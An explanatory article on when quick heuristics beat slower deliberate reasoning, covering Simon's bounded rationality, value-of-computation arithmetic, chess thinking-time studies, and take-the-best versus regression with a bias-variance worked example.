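# Heuristics versus deliberate reasoning: when a quick, good-enough method beats a slower ideal one

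## What is being traded when someone uses a quick method instead of a better one?

A heuristic is a method that ignores some information or skips some steps to reach a usable answer quickly. People use heuristics when they price a house or choose a chess move, usually because a more careful method would take longer than they have or because they never learned it. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have studied when this is sensible, and they still disagree about much of the answer.

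In a standard example, a baseball outfielder trying to catch a fly ball could in principle compute its trajectory and run to where it will land. This would require the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass, air friction and gravity, and would still leave out wind and spin. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, contrasts this calculation with the gaze heuristic, which needs only one quantity, the angle between the player's line of sight and the ground. Once the ball is high in the air, the player looks at it, runs, and adjusts running speed to keep that angle constant.

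If the ball is at height h above the player's eyes and at horizontal distance d, the tangent of the angle of gaze is h/d. If the player runs so that this angle stays constant as the ball falls, d shrinks in proportion to h and reaches zero when the ball comes down to eye level. The player meets the ball without calculating where it will land. While the ball is still climbing, the player instead runs so that its image rises at a steady rate. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front.

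The experiments that Gigerenzer reviews found that outfielders catch the ball on the run, sometimes follow a slight arc, and are poor at judging where it will land. A player who computed the landing point would sprint straight to it and wait.

This does not quite settle how outfielders reach the ball. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had people chase virtual balls under simulated gravity that was sometimes 10% stronger or weaker than the Earth's. A model in which the runner keeps re-estimating the landing point fitted the paths of the eleven people whose data they kept better than a gaze-type heuristic did. In ordinary gravity the two accounts predict nearly the same paths, so earlier results in favour of the heuristic do not rule the model out. However, the experimenters told people to head for where they thought the ball would land and hid the ball for the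 last tenth of its flight, which may have encouraged prediction.

Their model also requires far less than solving the equations of flight. It estimates the remaining flight time at launch as T = 2sω/(gθ), where s is the ball's diameter, ω is the rate at which the angle of gaze rises, g is gravity and θ is the angle the ball spans in the runner's view. The runner treats size and gravity as familiar and corrects the estimate along the way. On that reading, it remains open which short cut fielders take.

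### What a method costs

Deliberate reasoning is slow, step-by-step thinking that compares options or works out consequences before answering. It differs from the ideal method for a problem, which is the one that would give the best answer if time, data and skill were unlimited. A student who works through a long calculation with the wrong formula is reasoning deliberately but isn't using the ideal method.

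People who solve a Rubik's cube accept extra moves in exchange for a method they can learn. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020) explains that computer analysis has found the shortest solution from every starting position, and it never takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. These methods require memorising a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and pass through intermediate goals such as finishing one side.

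The trade-off involves four factors. The first is the time and effort a method takes each time it is used. The second is the time needed to learn it, which for the cube means memorising the sequences. The third is error, the gap between the method's answer and the best one, which in this case is about 30 extra moves. The fourth is the time and effort spent choosing a method, such as an evening a beginner spends comparing guides before starting on the cube.

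The effort of choosing is the easiest part of the trade to overlook. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1978) argued that economists who tried to make their theory of perfect rationality more realistic by putting a price on information had given their decision maker even more to compute. The decision maker already had to work out supply and demand curves, and now also had to work out how much it was worth spending to know those curves better.

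How much each drawback matters depends on the choice a person is making. Someone with a single problem decides how long to think by weighing the effort of continuing against the errors that more thought might remove. Someone who expects many similar problems also has to decide whether to learn a better method, which depends on how hard it is to learn and how often they will use it. Griffiths notes that information is more valuable the more chances a person will have to use it, which is one proposed explanation of why children explore so much. People can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other. Someone with a deadline tonight may be right to use the rough method even if they should learn the better one eventually.

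### How the idea developed

"Heuristic" comes from a Greek verb meaning "to find". In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya used the word for the study of how people discover solutions, and recommended methods such as trying a simpler related problem or working backwards from the result. A heuristic in Pólya's sense need not reduce accuracy, because it helps someone find a proof, and the proof must still be valid on its own.

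Simon came to the subject from public administration. In the mid-1930s he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together, and found that the two constantly disagreed about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. His economics textbooks implied that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Simon recalled in the lecture that they couldn't, because nobody knew how to measure it.

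Simon turned this into a general objection in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed that people could attach a definite value to every possible outcome and rank all of them consistently. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He proposed instead to study the rational behaviour that is possible with the information and computing capacity people actually have. According to Competition Policy International, he introduced the name "bounded rationality" for this two years later in his book *Models of Man*.

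Simon's best-known example of such behaviour is satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer above it, even though a buyer with $25,000 might have turned up a week later. Simon also worked out that an ideal seller would set each day's acceptance price equal to the average price they could expect from waiting and continuing to set prices in the best way. Calculating that requires the probability of every possible offer on every later day. A real seller starts high and adjusts the price as offers come in. With experience, the standard rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce, so a seller in a bad market does not hold out for ever.

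Simon argues that the full calculation is often intractable, meaning that it would take far more steps than anyone could carry out. His example is chess, where nothing is hidden and a player could in principle trace every line of play. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Checking them all at a billion a second would take roughly thirty million years. Simon's player instead picks a move that might lead to a clearly won position, looks at the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. This method finds a good move without proving that it is the best, and in the two positions Simon tried, it cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100.

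This argument supports using some kind of short cut more strongly than it supports any particular one. The figures are rough estimates of the work exhaustive checking would take, so they do not rule out a cleverer exact method. More computing power can also make an ideal solution feasible, as it did for the Rubik's cube. Simon pointed out that the saving in chess depends on players being able to recognise a significant share of the won positions as won.

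In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave heuristics a worse reputation. They studied people who judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, or by how easily examples come to mind. Measured against the rules of probability, these judgments had systematic errors. For instance, people paid too little attention to how common something is in the population or to how small a sample was. *Why Humble Farmers May in Fact Grow Bigger Potatoes*, a paper on decisions in sport, quotes Tversky and Kahneman's remark that "in general, these heuristics are quite useful", but their experiments were about the biases.

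Gigerenzer responded partly by questioning the standard used to judge heuristics. He argues that the rules of rational choice apply where a person knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed much of the theory, thought it didn't cover even planning a picnic. Gigerenzer also complains that later writers changed the meaning of Simon's term "bounded rationality". Many economists took it to mean optimisation with extra constraints, and many psychologists took it to mean a catalogue of human error, while Simon had wanted to know how people decide when the conditions for optimising are missing. Gigerenzer and his colleagues prefer the term "ecological rationality", meaning the fit between a method and the environment in which it is used. A review he co-wrote found little or no evidence that breaking the axioms of choice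 makes people less healthy, wealthy or happy. This puts the burden of proof on those who assume that such errors do damage, though it doesn't show that the errors are harmless.

### Two defences of heuristics

Simon's chess player and Gigerenzer's outfielder point to different reasons for using a heuristic, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

One answer is the accuracy-effort trade-off, in which the quick method loses some accuracy but saves effort that is worth more. *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, for example, treats effort as a strategy's drawback and accuracy as its benefit. The house seller and the chess player both fit this description. The chess player would not look at only 100 lines of play if getting the results of all 10²⁴ took no effort.

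The other is the less-is-more effect, in which using less information or computation gives a more accurate answer, even when using more would take no extra time or effort. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, present it as a challenge to the classical view that saving effort must mean more error. The research they review indicates that leaving out information can improve judgments, for instance when the outcome is hard to predict or the sample is small. A model with many adjustable parts tends to fit random quirks of the sample as well as the underlying pattern, and those quirks then distort its predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make the stronger claim that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that uses more resources. The most studied case is take-the-best, a rule that chooses between two options using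 the most reliable cue that distinguishes them.

Google Flu Trends tried to use 50 million search terms to predict the share of doctor visits that were due to flu. When its predictions went wrong, the engineers made the algorithm more complex, but it got no better. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that the most recent count of flu-related visits alone predicted better. A simple rule like this has beaten an elaborate method that people had mistaken for the ideal one, although by definition nothing can beat a method that really is ideal.

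The two defences lead to opposite advice for someone with a free afternoon and a fast computer. If the heuristic only saved effort, the slower method is now the right one. If less is more for that problem, the extra work will make the answer worse. Supporting the trade-off requires knowing what the time is worth and how much harm the errors do, while supporting a less-is-more claim requires testing the heuristic against the fuller method on new cases. The less-is-more claim is the bolder one, and one successful test does not show that the same heuristic will do better on other problems.

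### Quick, slow, conscious and correct

People can use heuristics consciously as well as by gut feeling, and deliberate reasoning can still give wrong answers. Most outfielders cannot explain the rule they use to catch a ball, but beginning sailors learn a version of it in words, which is to change course if another boat stays at a constant angle. The pilots of US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines after hitting geese in January 2009, consciously used another version. A point on the ground that an aircraft cannot reach rises in the windshield. The pilots saw the airport rising, so they landed on the Hudson River. Gigerenzer argues from such cases that the same process can run with or without awareness, and he criticises theories that limit heuristics to the unconscious mind.

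Slow methods can also fail. Early in the Second World War, British controllers using radar to guide fighters towards enemy aircraft repeatedly fell short of their target of a 90% interception rate, despite special calculating devices and increasingly complex mathematics. An impatient commander then reached 90% by eye. Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence, turned the commander's approach into a fixed-angle rule, much like the outfielder's, and the controllers learned it. Gigerenzer takes this story from a single historical analysis, and its further claim that the rule was decisive in the Battle of Britain needs more support than one source.

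Herbert Simon and three colleagues wanted a rule for keeping factory production steady when demand fluctuates, but the exact calculation required too much computation. They therefore assumed that all the costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best rule a simple linear one that needed only the average of expected sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory in their equations but, Simon wrote, at best satisfactory for a real one. Other analysts use a more realistic model and accept a solution that is good but not optimal. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

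## How much is another minute of thinking worth?

Thinking longer about a problem makes sense if it is likely to improve the answer by more than the time is worth. In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good made this trade-off part of the definition of a rational choice. His "type I" rationality means taking the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. His "type II" rationality also takes into account the time and effort of thinking, so acting on a rough estimate can be rational.

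Twenty years later, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this idea to let a program decide which calculations to do. They treated each calculation as an action with benefits and drawbacks, an approach that became known as rational metareasoning.

### The value of a computation

Suppose a traveller can choose between a bus that takes 30 minutes and a train that takes either 20 or 50, depending on the connection. If both train times are equally likely, the train averages 35 minutes, so a traveller who stops thinking now should take the bus. Working through the timetable would show how long the train will take. Half the time, the traveller would switch to the train and save 10 minutes. Otherwise they would stay with the bus and save nothing. The average saving is 5 minutes, so working through the timetable is worthwhile if it takes less than 5 minutes.

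In general, let a₀ be the action that looks best now and a₁ the action that will look best after more thought. The benefit of the thought is U(a₁) − U(a₀), where U is the value of each action judged with the better information. Nobody knows a₁ beforehand, so the thinker has to average over the results that the thought might produce. Subtracting the cost of the time gives:

value of computation = E[U(a₁) − U(a₀)] − cost of the time

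Here E stands for the average over possible results. If the thought leaves the choice unchanged, a₁ is the same as a₀ and the benefit is zero. So uncertainty alone doesn't make thinking worthwhile. If the train took either 35 or 50 minutes, the traveller wouldn't know which, but the bus would be at least as fast in both cases, so checking the timetable would have no benefit.

Applying this formula to every step of thought would itself take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, apply it to whole methods instead. If a person uses method s on a problem, its value is

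VOC(s) = E[U] − γ × E[T]

where U is the value of the action that the method leads to, T is the time the method takes, and γ is the opportunity cost of a unit of time, meaning what the person could have gained by using it for something else. The gain from replacing a quick method with a slow one is the difference between their two values.

For example, suppose a quick rule is right 80% of the time and takes 10 seconds, while an analysis is right 95% of the time and takes 120 seconds. Time costs one cent a second, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. If a right answer is worth V dollars, the rule is worth 0.80V − 0.10 and the analysis is worth 0.95V − 1.20. The analysis is worth more when 0.15V is greater than 1.10, or when V is more than about $7.33.

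| Value of a right answer | Net value of the quick rule | Net value of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $3.90 | $3.55 |
| $7.33 | $5.76 | $5.76 |
| $20.00 | $15.90 | $17.80 |

The threshold is the cost of the extra time divided by the extra accuracy. At five cents a second, it rises to $36.67. If wrong answers do damage, V becomes the difference in value between being right and being wrong. At the earlier, lower time cost, a right answer worth $2 would justify the analysis if a wrong one cost $6, because V would be $8.

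The result changes when the time would otherwise go to more problems of the same kind. In an hour, the rule handles 360 problems and gets 288 right, while the analysis handles 30 and gets 28 or 29 right. Doubling the value of a right answer doubles both totals, so the rule does better however high the stakes are, unless wrong answers are very harmful. Lieder and Griffiths account for other uses of the time in their model, which estimates γ from the rate at which the person has been earning rewards. A person who earns a lot per minute should therefore spend less time on each problem.

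### Do chess players think longer when it pays?

Online chess is a convenient test of whether people behave this way, because the clock records the time spent on every move and a player who runs out of time loses. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on Lichess in 2019. The games had eleven clock settings, from one minute per player to half an hour with 20 seconds added after each move. The researchers left out the openings, which players often prepare in advance, and the late stages of very long games.

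They measured the benefit of thinking with the chess program Stockfish. They took Stockfish's preferred move after a search of depth 1 as the choice a player would make without planning, and they treated a search of depth 15, at which Stockfish plays above grandmaster level, as the truth. They then scored both searches' preferred moves with the deep search and converted the scores into chances of winning. The benefit of thinking is how much higher that chance is for the deep search's move.

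In one of their example positions, the shallow search selects taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that this capture lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that offering to exchange queens prevents the mate. More thinking is valuable here because it changes the move and avoids a loss. In another position, both searches select the same capture, so the measured benefit of thinking longer is zero.

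Players spent longer on moves where the benefit was larger in all eleven clock settings. When the benefit rose from zero to 0.4, a 40-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting clock in both cases. The extra time grew more slowly as the benefit became larger.

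Stronger players matched their time to the benefit of thinking longer more closely than weaker players did in every setting. The difference was modest, and the correlation between time and benefit was low at all levels, roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The difference might have arisen because the shallow search resembled the first thoughts of strong players more than those of weak ones. Russek and colleagues therefore replaced the search with a model trained to imitate lower-rated players, and the pattern remained.

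This measure assumes that players know what the deep search will find, which they can't. The researchers therefore also calculated an expected benefit. They treated the player's estimate of each candidate move as uncertain, with more uncertainty where the shallow and deep scores differed more, and averaged the benefit over the possible results. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the first measure did. Players also took longer when the expected benefit was high but the deep search only confirmed their first choice, which is sensible because they couldn't have known that before checking.

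In chess, the harm from using up time can also be measured. Russek and colleagues calculated how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. The loss in winning chances grew more than proportionally with the time spent on a move, and it depended on how much time remained. A player who responded ideally to these losses would spend more time on more valuable decisions, with each increase in value adding less time than the last. The players showed this pattern. Other explanations could produce the same curve. For instance, people generally respond more slowly when they have more options, and that effect also levels off, but it doesn't explain why the pattern depends on the clock setting.

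Players matched the ideal only approximately. An ideal player would speed up steadily as the clock ran down, but real players moved slowest with a moderate amount of time left and faster near the start and end. The study also treats planning as all or nothing and does not identify how players judge when to stop.

### Do they adjust enough?

A player can think longer about the right positions and still think too long about all of them. The economist Greg Howard tested whether players do this. If a player divides time ideally, the last second spent on a move adds as much to the chance of winning as it would have added later in the game. If it adds less, the player should have moved sooner.

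Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used about 68 million Lichess moves from April 2017. He estimated how the chance of winning depends on the position and both clocks, which shows how much using another second lowers that chance. To measure the benefit of that second, he compared the same player at the same move number, in positions that Stockfish scored similarly, in games with different time limits. A player takes longer in a five-minute game than in a three-minute one mainly because more time is available, so any improvement in the moves shows the effect of the extra time.

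In one-minute games, an extra second of thought improved the chance of winning by at most 1.1 percentage points through a better move, but reduced it by 1.7 points through lost time. Thirty-second games showed a similar imbalance. Five-minute games did too, although that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Howard made. He estimates that players in these games thought for roughly 40% too long, assuming the harm from lost time was about twice the benefit of a better move. The measured ratio in the two fastest settings was closer to 1.5, which by the same arithmetic gives about 25%. However, his method can overstate the benefit of extra time, so the true excess may be larger.

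The excess came mostly from weaker players. In the fastest games, a second of thinking hurt the lowest-rated fifth three to six times as much as it helped them. Howard found no detectable misallocation of time by the best players, but this doesn't show that they divide it perfectly. Players also thought too long when they had little time left, most clearly in games of three minutes or less. Weaker players sped up when time was short, but not enough.

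A small change to the chess website Lichess, a low-time warning, seems to have helped players. In one-minute games, the site beeps and turns the clock red when a player has 10 seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and their average mistake grew by about 0.37 pawns (a pawn is the usual unit for scoring an advantage). Howard argues that they were still better off because the time they saved was worth more than the move quality they lost. He could not rule out that the beep makes some players rush too much.

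Together, the two studies show that chess players think longer when more thought is worth more, and that experienced players do this better. Under severe time pressure, though, less skilled players keep thinking about a move when they would do better to settle for an adequate one. Both studies cover people who chose to play chess online, and Howard's sample favours those who had their games analysed afterwards. He suspects that people in general allocate their attention less well than these players do.

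### Why the moves players think about longest are worse

A study of professional chess seems to contradict all this. In a 2026 interview, the economist Uwe Sunde said the main finding was that faster decisions were associated with better ones (LMU Munich, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, 2026). A reader could easily take that as advice to think less.

The original study, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026), covers more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 chess games between players rated at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level. They were played in person between 2014 and 2017, in classical, rapid and blitz formats. The researchers dropped each player's first 15 moves and checked whether the rest matched the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. They compared moves by the same player within the same game,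 so differences between fast and slow players cannot explain the result.

They also adjusted for the time left on the clock, the amount of searching Stockfish needed, and the gap between the best and second-best moves. Each extra minute spent on a move in classical chess was then associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. The drop was 10.8 points a minute in rapid chess and 0.9 points a second in blitz, where most games allow about three minutes per player. The chance fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so a few obvious instant moves do not explain the decline.

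The same analysis found the opposite pattern for time remaining. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock played better, by about 0.6 points for each additional minute in rapid chess. In the interview, Sunde described this as the difference between "spending time" and "having time".

The difficulty of the positions explains most of the puzzle. In an invented example, a player gets easy positions right 95% of the time after 5 seconds, and hard positions right 40% of the time after 5 seconds and 55% after 30. A sensible player spends 5 seconds on the easy positions and 30 on the hard ones. The slow moves are then right much less often than the fast ones, even though the extra time raised accuracy in the hard positions from 40% to 55%.

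Howard found both effects in the same data. In a simple comparison of moves from three-minute and five-minute games, each extra second of thought is associated with a move 0.02 to 0.04 pawns worse. He then looked only at the extra time players took because their game had a longer limit, an average of 1.7 seconds a move, and found that each extra second improved the move by about 0.03 pawns. Players choose to spend longer on harder moves, but a longer time limit gives them more time on easy and hard moves alike.

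Sunde and colleagues had adjusted for several measures of difficulty, so they attribute the remaining association to how hard the player finds the position, which a chess engine does not fully capture. They explain it with models in which a person gathers evidence until one option is far enough ahead. Strong evidence ends the search early and usually points to the right move. A player who is still undecided after several minutes has probably found only weak evidence and is therefore more likely to make a mistake.

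The study does not establish Sunde's further suggestion, made in the interview, that extra minutes "simply cannot fix" this kind of difficulty. Nobody assigned the thinking times, so the study cannot show how well the players would have done if they had stopped sooner. Howard's comparison comes closer to showing this, and it indicates that extra time did help, although for much weaker players in much faster games. A long think is a sign that the problem is hard, but whether to continue still depends on what another minute is likely to change.

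### Choosing a method without spending the saving

The arithmetic for the quick rule and the analysis used figures that people rarely have: how accurate each method is, how long it takes, and what a right answer is worth. Finding these out also takes time. If a right answer is worth $10, the analysis is better than the rule by 40 cents, which at one cent a second is 40 seconds of time. Someone who spends a minute deciding between the two loses more than they could gain by choosing correctly.

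A careful person might therefore ask how long to spend choosing. But answering that also takes time, so they would have to decide how long to spend on the answer, and so on without end. This regress problem is a more general form of Simon's complaint about putting a price on information, and it is the subject of the economist Barton Lipman's 1991 paper "How to Decide How to Decide How to...". Lieder and Griffiths add that fully weighing each method's benefits against the time and effort it takes would usually take much longer than just running the most accurate method.

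People nevertheless choose methods fairly well. Lieder and Griffiths review experiments from the 1980s in which John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between risky options. Under time pressure people switched to fast heuristics, and with more time they used more accurate methods. When a few outcomes carried most of the probability, people also concentrated on those and neglected the rest. This makes sense because if one outcome has a 70% chance, comparing what each option pays in that case usually identifies the better option. If four outcomes are equally likely, considering only one ignores three quarters of the probability.

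Payne's participants behaved as if they had weighed time and effort against benefits, but the regress makes it unlikely that they did so explicitly. Many researchers therefore turned to learning as an explanation. In a 2006 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, people chose repeatedly between investments described by several attributes. Within minutes, participants for whom a single attribute determined the better investment learned to use a heuristic that ignored the rest, while the others learned to combine several attributes.

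In Rieskamp and Otto's model, people become more likely to use a method after it has worked. This stops the regress, because they never have to calculate which method is best. But they learn only which method does best on average in a given setting. If problems in that setting vary, they will use the same method on problems that suit it and on problems that don't.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how well each method will perform on a particular problem. In their model, a person notices simple features of the problem, such as its size, and gives each feature a weight for each method. One weighted sum predicts how good the result will be, and another predicts how long the method will take. The person multiplies the predicted time by the opportunity cost of time, subtracts that cost from the predicted reward, and picks the method with the highest total. After using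 a method, the person adjusts the weights based on the actual result and time.

If the model always picked the method with the highest prediction, it might never retry one that went badly once. To avoid this, it draws its weights at random from the range that past experience makes plausible. That range is narrow for a familiar method, so the predictions hardly vary, but it is wide for an unfamiliar one, so that method sometimes has the highest prediction and is chosen.

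On this account, choosing a method requires only a quick estimate, which Lieder and Griffiths think the brain could make in a fraction of a second. But people must first learn to make that estimate well, by trying methods and sometimes using the wrong one. Someone facing an unfamiliar kind of problem has no reliable weights to base the estimate on, which may be why weaker chess players judge their time poorly.

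### The sorting experiment

To test their model against the simpler learning theories, Lieder and Griffiths needed a task in which the best method depends on easily visible features, so they chose sorting a list of numbers. One method, cocktail sort, sweeps back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Another, merge sort, builds short sorted lists and combines them into longer ones. For a list of 32 numbers, merge sort needs 80 comparisons whether the list is already in order or exactly reversed, while cocktail sort needs 31 if it is in order and 496 if it is reversed.

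The researchers first measured how long 200 online participants took with each method. A comparison took about 0.19 seconds in cocktail sort and 1.10 seconds in merge sort, so merge sort is faster only when it saves many comparisons. From these timings, they concluded that people should use merge sort for long lists in nearly reversed order and cocktail sort for short or nearly sorted lists.

Another 100 people then practised both methods, with an interface that made them carry out each step correctly. Next they saw 18 lists and chose a method for each. Six lists were long and nearly reversed, six were long and nearly sorted, and six were short and nearly sorted. The researchers told participants that they would have to sort one of the lists with the method they had picked for it, so a bad choice could waste several minutes of their time.

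In simulations, the feature-based model predicted that more than 70% of participants would choose the method that suited the list. Three earlier learning models predicted that people would consistently fail to do so, even when the researchers tried several definitions of success and gave one of the models categories designed for this task. In the experiment, participants chose merge sort for an average of 4.9 of the 6 long, nearly reversed lists (about 82%), compared with the 3 expected from random choice.

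The participants had practised on reversed lists of no more than 16 numbers, so they were applying what they had learned to longer ones. A theory in which people only remember which method works best overall has trouble explaining this. The result is less informative about how people choose a method. Some participants may have noticed that a list ran backwards and reasoned, without any learned weights, that swapping neighbours would be very slow. Sorting by explicit instructions is also more visible and deliberate than most choices between mental short cuts.

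### Do people switch between rules at all?

All these theories assume that people choose among several separate methods. Recent work on which rules best describe people's choices raises some doubt about that. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between two products when they see ratings from several experts and know how reliable each expert is. They built a system of AI agents that proposed theories written as computer programs, designed experiments to tell them apart, recruited participants online, and revised whichever theory did worse.

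The system started with take-the-best, using the experts as cues, and a weighted sum. The weighted sum adds up all the ratings, each weighted by the expert's reliability. After ten experiments with 250 people, the most successful theory was a more flexible weighted sum that raises each expert's reliability to a power, which varies from person to person. At a power of zero, every expert counts equally, a rule called tallying. At one, the theory is the ordinary weighted sum. At a high power, the most reliable expert outweighs all the others together, and the choices look like take-the-best.

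This theory also predicted choices in an older study by other researchers better than the three standard rules did. Its average squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the ordinary weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. The lead over the weighted sum is small given the uncertainty in these figures. The theory more decisively beat another one the system had produced, in which people alternate between take-the-best and a weighted sum. Across the ten experiments, that theory's error was about five times as large.

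A second series of experiments replaced simple approval or disapproval with ratings on a scale. The winning theory there added diminishing returns, so the step from 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues then registered their predictions and tested them on new participants. When one product was one point better low on the scale and the other was one point better high on it, people chose the first 58% of the time. Take-the-best, tallying and the ordinary weighted sum do not predict this preference. Moving a whole comparison up the scale also weakened people's preferences, but only from 77% to 75%, which is weak support for the theory.

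These results concern what people choose, and different mental processes can lead to the same choice. Still, they suggest that people may sometimes adapt to a problem by changing how much weight they give the less reliable information. If so, the switch to fast heuristics that Payne and his colleagues saw under time pressure could be a rise in the power, with people relying more on the best cue as the deadline approaches. Testing this would require giving the same people the same choices with and without a deadline, and checking whether a change in the power explains the difference better than a change of rule.

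## When does a simple rule predict better than a full model?

Take-the-best, tallying and weighted sums are methods of prediction as well as theories of how people choose, so researchers can also test which of them predicts most accurately. Tests since the 1970s have repeatedly shown that simple rules predict about as well as models that use all the data, and sometimes better. Researchers accept most of these results but disagree about whether the rules succeed because they are simple.

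### Two rules and three cities

Gigerenzer and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein first tested take-the-best on a quiz question: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? The cues are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is the share of right answers it gives when the two cities differ on it:

validity = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. When only one of two cities had a top-league team, that city was larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of 0.87.

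Gigerenzer and Brighton divide take-the-best into three rules. The search rule is to check the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest. The stopping rule is to stop at the first cue on which the cities differ. The decision rule is to choose the city that has that feature. Tallying has no search order. It counts the features each city has and chooses the city with more.

| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
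|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition site | 0.91 | yes | no | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | no | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes | no |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes |
| Inhabitants, early 1990s | | 627,000 | 551,000 | 511,000 |

Someone who uses take-the-best to compare Essen with Bremen stops at the first cue and correctly chooses Essen, without learning that Bremen has a football team and is a state capital. Tallying gives Bremen four features and Essen three, so it wrongly chooses Bremen. But Leipzig has the same five cue values as Essen, so when Leipzig is compared with Bremen, take-the-best chooses Leipzig and tallying chooses Bremen, which is now the right answer. Finding out which rule is better therefore requires scoring both over many pairs.

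The usual full model for such a problem is multiple linear regression, a weighted sum of the cues whose weights minimise the squared error on cases with known answers. Unlike take-the-best and tallying, regression also adjusts for overlap between cues. If most state capitals have universities, for example, the two cues partly repeat each other, and regression changes their weights accordingly.

### The test on 20 data sets

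In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 problems, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate or which of two houses sold for more. Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression. The researchers fitted each method to part of a data set and then tested it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, give the average results:

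| Method | Cues looked up | Right on known cases | Right on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One random cue | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit it, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones. Take-the-best fell by only four and finished three points ahead, while using less than a third of the information. Even a rule that checked the cues in random order and stopped at the first one that distinguished the options came within three points of regression. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, experienced ones typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

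Three points is a small lead, and the set-up may have helped the simple rules. The researchers split every numerical cue at the median into yes or no, which removed detail that regression could have used.

Regression may also have been easy to beat. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer therefore compared take-the-best with more flexible methods on four of the problems. One copies the answer from the most similar past case, and two others build decision trees. Take-the-best was more accurate at most or all sample sizes.

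Whether a simple rule predicts better depends partly on the amount of data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price problem and found that take-the-best beat regression when both had learned from 20 comparisons, but regression was better with 100.

### Why a better fit can predict worse

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a weather example. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the 30 known temperatures more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on the other days. The more flexible curves followed chance variation in the sample, such as a warm day in a cold week.

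To separate the sources of error, imagine fitting the same model to many different samples of the same size. Bias is the gap between its average prediction and the true value. Variance is how widely its predictions scatter around their own average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. The average squared error is then

error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose houses of a certain kind sell for $300,000 on average. A flexible model estimates $280,000 or $320,000 equally often, depending on which past sales are in its sample. Its average estimate is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 20² = 400 (in thousands of dollars, squared). A rigid model estimates $308,000 or $312,000 equally often. Its average estimate is $10,000 too high, so its squared bias is 10² = 100, but its variance is only 2² = 4. If individual prices vary around their average with a variance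 of 100, the expected squared error is 0 + 400 + 100 = 500 for the flexible model and 100 + 4 + 100 = 204 for the rigid one.

| Amount of data | Flexible model | Rigid model |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 0 + 400 + 100 = 500 | 100 + 4 + 100 = 204 |
| Four times as much | 0 + 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 1 + 100 = 201 |
| Sixteen times as much | 0 + 25 + 100 = 125 | 100 + 0.25 + 100 = 200.25 |

More data reduces variance but not bias. With a small sample, the rigid model predicts much better than the flexible one. With four times as much data, the two are almost equal, and with more than that, the flexible model predicts better.

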